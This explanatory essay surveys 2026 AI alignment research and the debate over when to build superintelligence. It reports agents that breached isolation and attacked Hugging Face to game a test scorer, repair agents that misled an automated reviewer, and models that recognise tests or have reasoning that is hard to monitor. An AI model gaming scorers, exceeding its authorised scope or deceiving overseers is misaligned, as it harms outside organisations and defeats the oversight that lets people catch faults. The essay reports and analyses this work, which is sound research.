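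*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict that training a model to give bad answers on a narrow task can make it generally bad. It also reports that a model can learn to give bad answers only on that task, but that becoming generally bad is a more stable and efficient solution for the network. Developers therefore can't assume that a flaw in one part of the training data will affect only the related task.

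### How common the effect is

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o became misaligned, as in the original experiment, but only two of the 12 open models did in both training runs.

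By contrast, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found emergent misalignment in all four models it tested, at rates of about 17% to 35%. The training data probably explain much of the difference. That study used medical, legal and security datasets from earlier work, and giving bad medical advice is closer to hurting someone than writing flawed code is.

Stopping the training earlier may prevent most of the problem. In the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. Both results could be right, because a model's error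 on its training data can keep falling after it has learned to do the task. A developer who wanted the last small gain in performance might still have to accept some misalignment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The experiments so far used training that researchers had designed to go wrong, but in July 2026 OpenAI had a serious incident that nobody intended. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

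Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they started looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They made some of this effort because they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, which, as far as METR knows, it did not do.

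The attack looks much like the instrumental behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since it was only a step towards a higher score. The agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway, so understanding their instructions better would not have stopped them. Some agents also ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group, which fits less neatly with the idea of a system pursuing its own reward.

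Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators inferred the motive partly from the agents' written reasoning. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read them and warn that those systems were often unreliable.

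The underlying cause of this behaviour is still unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs taught it. Rewards for passing impossible tests could have done so, but METR's account of the agents' aims doesn't establish where they learned the behaviour.

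OpenAI accepts that a model can cause this kind of harm without a malicious user. Its *Path to Astra* says a model with advanced hacking abilities needs a very high standard of alignment, as well as safeguards that quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that in September the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company has little reason to invent a bad result about its own product. The decision suggests that a newer model doesn't automatically behave better, and it shows that tests can catch a problem before release.

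### Whether more capable models behave better

Research on model size gives some cause for concern. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the two open models that consistently became misaligned both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, larger ones tended to be more affected (a correlation of 0.67), and models that started out better aligned deteriorated more.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen3, a family of open models. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on its own outputs and measured how much more often it then complied with harmful requests. The increase was steadily larger for larger models, from 0.6 billion parameters to 32 billion. But the smaller models had complied more often to begin with, so the larger models did not necessarily end up complying more.

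These studies measure how easily a model's conduct can change for the worse. Released models can still improve, because developers also improve the training that teaches good conduct. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the company's new leading model and reports its best scores so far on an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic ran that audit itself, although METR and another outside organisation also tested the model before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is much harder to talk out of its safety rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

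Not every measure improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models in one set of tests. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. That could make future investigations like METR's more difficult.

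A model can also misbehave less often and still become more dangerous, because the expected harm depends on what it can do as well. If a new model attempted something harmful half as often as the old one but was three times as likely to succeed at each attempt, it would cause harm 50% more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, rates its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier, less capable Sonnet models.

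Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for Opus 5.5, up from "very low" for earlier models. In its system card for two models released shortly before Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it raised the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

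The rating combines several judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the misalignment the company knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. The "low" rating therefore applies to a model with its safeguards, and not necessarily to the same model without them.

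### AI that repairs other models

The strongest recent evidence that developers can correct bad conduct in models comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Anthropic researchers and colleagues (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in other models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the results.

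The researchers measured progress on each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

They then combined the benchmarks for each problem with a geometric mean, which rewards improvement on all of them. For example, a method that closed half the gap on each of two benchmarks would score 0.5. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 0.3, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero.

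The agents reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also beat the best proposals from 28 human researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would still typically be about 2.6 standard deviations better than average.

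The system also reduced flattery without eliminating it. In two runs that the researchers used to test parts of the system, the complete version closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Most of the target models were small, with two to seven billion parameters.

In a further test, closer to what a leading developer would need, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had received some alignment training before Sonnet began.

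Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Even so, an AI system that cheats while repairing another system's tendency to cheat can't yet replace human oversight. The approach also needs a benchmark for each problem, so it can't repair a fault that nobody has noticed.

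### What a good test result is worth

An engineer can test a bridge without worrying that it will behave better during the inspection. A capable model may recognise a test and behave accordingly, and then a good result gives much less reason for confidence. If a well-behaved model always passes, the chance that a model which has passed is in fact badly behaved is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{m\,[r + (1 - r)q]}{m\,[r + (1 - r)q] + (1 - m)}$$

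- $m$ is the chance, before the test, that the model would misbehave in real use.
- $r$ is the chance that such a model recognises the test and behaves well because of it.
- $q$ is the chance that it passes by luck if it doesn't recognise the test.

If we assume that $m$ is 10% and $q$ is 5%, a pass lowers the chance that the model is badly behaved from 10% to about 0.6% when the model never recognises the test. When it recognises the test 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

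More tests help if the model sometimes fails to recognise that it is being tested. If it passed ten independent tests, the chance would fall to about 1.3%. But if the tests share a feature that reveals that they are tests, the model may recognise all ten, and the chance would stay at about 8%. Realistic and varied tests are therefore more useful than many similar ones. Anthropic says it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

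Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and they caused the damage by trying to pass it. The model trained on 80 flawed environments behaved badly only when it could see a grader, so a developer who tested it in ordinary conversations alone would have thought it safe.

One limitation Anthropic lists for its risk assessment is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outside critics think developers should acknowledge more limitations. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that some of the system card's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, although it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to both OpenAI and Anthropic drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests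 of everyday use. This criticism is fair, but the tests are still useful because they can reveal faults, even when passing them shows little about alignment.

### People who want to do harm

A model could do exactly what its user wants and still cause a disaster if the user wants to hurt people. This problem is hard to avoid in medicine. Gene therapies, for instance, use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, so some of the skills needed to make them would also help someone make a dangerous virus.

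Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known weapons, and CB-2 covers abilities relevant to making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limit how well it could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic both defines the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and it updated CB-2 in August.

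There is little evidence from real laboratories about how much AI helps. In the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

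Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a reduction of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues analyzed all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

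The trial is reassuring about novices using models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old, but much less so about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the participants lacked. Laboratory robots that sped up medical research could also make those skills less necessary for misuse.

Safeguards also hinder medical research. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology conversations is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 1,000 harmless conversations for every malicious one. Developers could block fewer harmless conversations by giving verified researchers wider access, but they would then have to decide whom to trust.

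## How optimists and pessimists weigh the benefits against the risks

A filter on dangerous biology questions gives up a little medical progress for a little safety. Deciding whether and when to build superintelligence involves the same kind of trade-off on a far larger scale. Many prominent optimists accept that superintelligence could kill everyone, and many pessimists accept that it could cure most diseases. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether a delay would make it less likely, how much people would gain from superintelligence, and whether the decision should take into account people who don't exist yet.

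### The main positions

Sam Altman expects enormous benefits from AI and wants companies to keep building it. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also takes the danger seriously, and wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His optimism therefore depends on developers solving alignment in time.

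Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats his prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons are that AI has started to help build its successors and that a more capable system behaving like the agents in the Hugging Face attack could do far more damage.

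Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They say training produces drives that only loosely match what it rewarded. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide almost none. They expect that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would use the Earth for those goals instead of keeping people alive, and that engineers couldn't learn from the mistake because nobody would survive it.

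The weakest step in the pessimists' argument is from "slightly wrong" values to a "fatal" outcome, since people with imperfect values often live together peacefully. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people have roughly equal power, whereas a superintelligence would be much more powerful than people. They want a global ban on advanced AI development, but Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They disagree with optimists much more about the probability of disaster and the timing than about the value of the benefits.

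Yoshua Bengio is especially worried about AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. In 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. He wants researchers to develop AI that helps with science but has no goals of its own.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both the promise and the danger of AI. They expect slow adoption, which would delay the benefits but also give people time to notice problems and fix them. However, some of the harms could arrive quickly even if the benefits arrive as slowly as they expect, because a new drug has to pass years of trials and a hacking agent doesn't need anybody's approval.

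AI researchers as a group are much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but they don't dismiss the risk. In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, though nobody has a reliable way to check such estimates.

### A break-even calculation for people alive today

Suppose that only people alive today count, and that a successful superintelligence would save everyone who was still living when it arrived. Launching it now has a probability $p$ of killing everyone. Waiting $t$ years lowers that probability to $q$, but a fraction $d$ of people die each year in the meantime. More people survive if we wait when

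$$q < 1 - \frac{1-p}{(1-d)^t}$$

About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so about 7% of people would die during a ten-year delay. If launching now carried a 20% risk, waiting ten years would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to below about 14%. The table gives the break-even risk for other assumed values.

| Delay | Deaths while waiting | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
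|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75% | 4.3% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 1.4% | 16.9% | 48.1% |
| 10 years | 7.3% | Never worthwhile | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| 20 years | 14% | Never worthwhile | 7.0% | 41.9% |
| 30 years | 20% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | 37.3% |

Different starting estimates of the risk could alone explain much of the disagreement about a pause. Someone who initially estimates the risk at 50% can justify a long delay even if safety research makes slow progress, while someone who starts at 5% can't justify waiting ten years even if the research removes the risk completely.

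By this calculation, a 1% risk of extinction equals about 16 months of ordinary deaths in expected deaths. Someone who rejects even that risk, as Bengio does, has to count future generations, think extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or doubt that superintelligence would save nearly everyone.

The calculation favours speed in two ways. It assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, and it ignores the years that people live while they wait. Someone who dies nine years into a delay misses the cure but has lived nine years that an immediate catastrophe would have taken away.

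McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time for alignment but also prolongs exposure to other threats it might reduce, such as engineered viruses. If those threats added a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year wait would have to cut a 20% AI risk to about 13%, instead of 14%, to be worthwhile. The same comparison could justify a much longer wait if AI were the largest threat and safety research were making good progress.

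The break-even point also differs from person to person. For someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, a two-year delay is about as bad as a 20% risk of catastrophe. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, even a ten-year delay is no worse than a 1% risk. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, although they may also care about their grandchildren's chances.

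### Why Bostrom gave two answers

Nick Bostrom has written a well-known argument for each side. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he started from the number of people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. By his most conservative estimate, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years wastes only a small share of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, that delay would lose 1% of it, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth the delay.

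The same paper says that the answer changes for someone who counts only existing people. Those people need to survive until the technology arrives, so someone who counts only them has to weigh speed against safety. The 2026 paper works out this case and deliberately leaves future generations aside. The two papers give different answers mainly because they count different people, and Bostrom doesn't claim that the 2026 paper settles what humanity should do.

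His 2026 paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The simplest version assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer life expectancy whenever the risk $x$ of killing everyone satisfies

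$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which means any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would fall to 33%. The astonishing first figure therefore comes mostly from the assumption about ageing, and no known therapy comes close to giving people 1,400 years.

The limit also shows that relying on average life expectancy alone can lead to strange conclusions. By the same arithmetic, people should accept a plan certain to kill 97% of them if the other 3% would live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, although some of them might accept a 97% risk for themselves if they were about to die anyway.

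Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

- $p_0$ is the risk of launching now.
- $r$ is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, $r$ is about 0.105.
- $m_0$ is the death rate before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets to 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
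- $m_1$ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400.

If the result is negative, the best choice under the model is to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still nearly 19%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. Delays are longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if it falls very fast and pointless if it falls very slowly.

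The case for haste looks much weaker once Bostrom's model has a realistic number of deaths in the near future. His formula uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. He chose 2.5% because it gives the right average remaining lifespan. No constant rate can match both that lifespan and the low number of deaths in the next decade. With 0.75% in the formula, the eight-month delay becomes about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. The true delay would be slightly shorter than 11 years because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

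A more detailed version of Bostrom's model treats the period after AGI exists as a separate stage. Researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with safety work, so a month of waiting might reduce the risk more than before. Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AGI is available and then being ready to pause, often for a few months to a few years. He warns that a badly run pause could push development towards less careful countries, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden jump when the pause ends.

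Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. That is a little unfair, because the paper recommends a pause at the most dangerous stage, but companies would then have to stop just when they had the most to gain from continuing. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The people who decide when to launch AGI may therefore choose a date that suits them rather than future generations.

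### How longer lives change the acceptable risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He finds that the answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which he measures with a number $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, doubling a rich person's consumption improves their life as much as doubling a poor person's does. When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption could make life only somewhat better than it is now.

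Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. With $\gamma = 1$, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With $\gamma = 2$, it's best to stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it's best not to use AI at all with either value of $\gamma$.

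His second model adds longer lives and a single risk of extinction at launch. For $\gamma = 2$ and his other assumptions, the value of the future is proportional to

$$U(g, m) = \frac{7}{0.01 + m} - \frac{1}{0.01 + m + g}$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of consumption and $m$ is the death rate. The 7 reflects the assumption that a year of life is currently worth six years of average consumption, and the 0.01 discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. The highest acceptable risk is

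$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U(\text{without AI})}{U(\text{with AI})}$$

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so $U$ is 325. If AI raises growth to 10% but leaves the death rate unchanged, $U$ rises only to about 342, and the acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, $U$ is about 458 and the acceptable risk is 29%.

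| What AI provides | $\gamma$ = 1.01 | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, same death rate | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, same death rate | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For someone with $\gamma$ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live, whereas extra consumption soon adds little to well-being. The economic argument therefore depends heavily on the medical claims. If AI lowered the death rate by only a tenth, the acceptable risk with $\gamma = 2$ and 10% growth would be about 10%, not 29%.

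In Jones's model, giving the future more weight can make society more or less cautious about AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk for $\gamma = 2$ from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. This doesn't contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, while Bostrom compares using it now with using it later and more safely. A large benefit is a much stronger reason against giving up a technology forever than against delaying it.

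Jones acknowledges this limitation and says it may be best to delay AI until researchers can't reduce the risk any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. According to a 2025 correction, an error in the code had affected the results, and some pauses are worthwhile after all.

### How much slower would be slow enough

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the delay is easy to justify even for those who care only about the present population. At most 1.5% of people alive today would die during a two-year delay, so it would only need to lower a 20% risk to 18.8% to be worthwhile.

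He proposes that companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement. Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

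In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If it took six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, the six waiting periods would add only 84 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the commitment hopelessly inadequate. He had already compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Amodei called the commitment an experiment and a small first step, so it is too early to treat it as his whole plan.

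The larger dispute is over how long alignment research will take. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

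Both plans have a serious gap. Amodei hasn't shown that one or two years would be enough, and Lifland's preferred plan needs an agreement that neither government has shown much interest in. Amodei's company would lose a lot of money in a long pause, whereas the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, would not.

### Cures without superintelligence

The choice would be easier if narrower AI could provide most of the medical benefits. A tool as specialised as AlphaFold cannot resist being shut down. Developers could build many more such tools to find drug targets, predict side effects or choose patients for trials, without building a system that could run a company or write its own successor.

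In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and his colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the data it has seen, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both give probabilities instead of committing to a single explanation. A researcher could ask how likely a compound is to slow Alzheimer's disease, and the system would estimate the chance without having a goal that favors any particular answer. Bengio and his colleagues suggest that it could also check whether an AI agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm.

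Critics can raise several objections:

- **People could turn it into an agent.** A short program could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Developers would have to prevent this as well as build the system.
- **It would be less profitable.** Customers pay for AI that finishes a job, so a company that sold only answers could lose business to one that sold agents.
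- **It wouldn't prevent misuse.** Its predictions could still help someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus.
- **It might not be capable enough.** Narrow tools have sped up drug design much more than they have helped with choosing the right target, and good science involves deciding which experiment to do next.

The last objection matters most for medicine, but it is weaker than it seems. A general superintelligence would also have to wait for trials, so its advantage over specialised AI might be modest for the first several years. The advantage could be much larger for problems such as ageing, where nobody yet knows which treatments to test.

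Even partial success against disease would mean fewer deaths while waiting for superintelligence. Suppose specialised AI cut the death rate from 0.75% to 0.25% a year. Then 2.5% of people would die during a ten-year delay instead of 7%, and the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk to below 18%. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He expects large reductions in mortality to take time because of clinical trials. He doesn't estimate how likely they are without AGI, although the answer could change his recommended launch date by decades.

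### Public statements and opinion polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement would allow specialised medical AI. It doesn't specify how to measure consensus, so its supporters could disagree about whether the ban should last five years or a century. In 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

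The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so a poll from an organisation without a position would be more persuasive.

The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, also found that the public was cautious about AI. In its April 2025 report, only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. Both groups were more hopeful about medicine, where 44% of the public and 84% of the experts expected a positive effect.

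Both polls predate the mathematical results and the hacking incidents of 2026, which could have changed opinions in either direction. They also cover only one country, though a launch would affect everyone. Someone who supports a ban in general might still feel differently if a particular treatment might arrive in time for a dying parent. To find out how people weigh the benefits against the risks, a poll would have to ask how many years they would wait for a cure in return for a given reduction in the risk of extinction.
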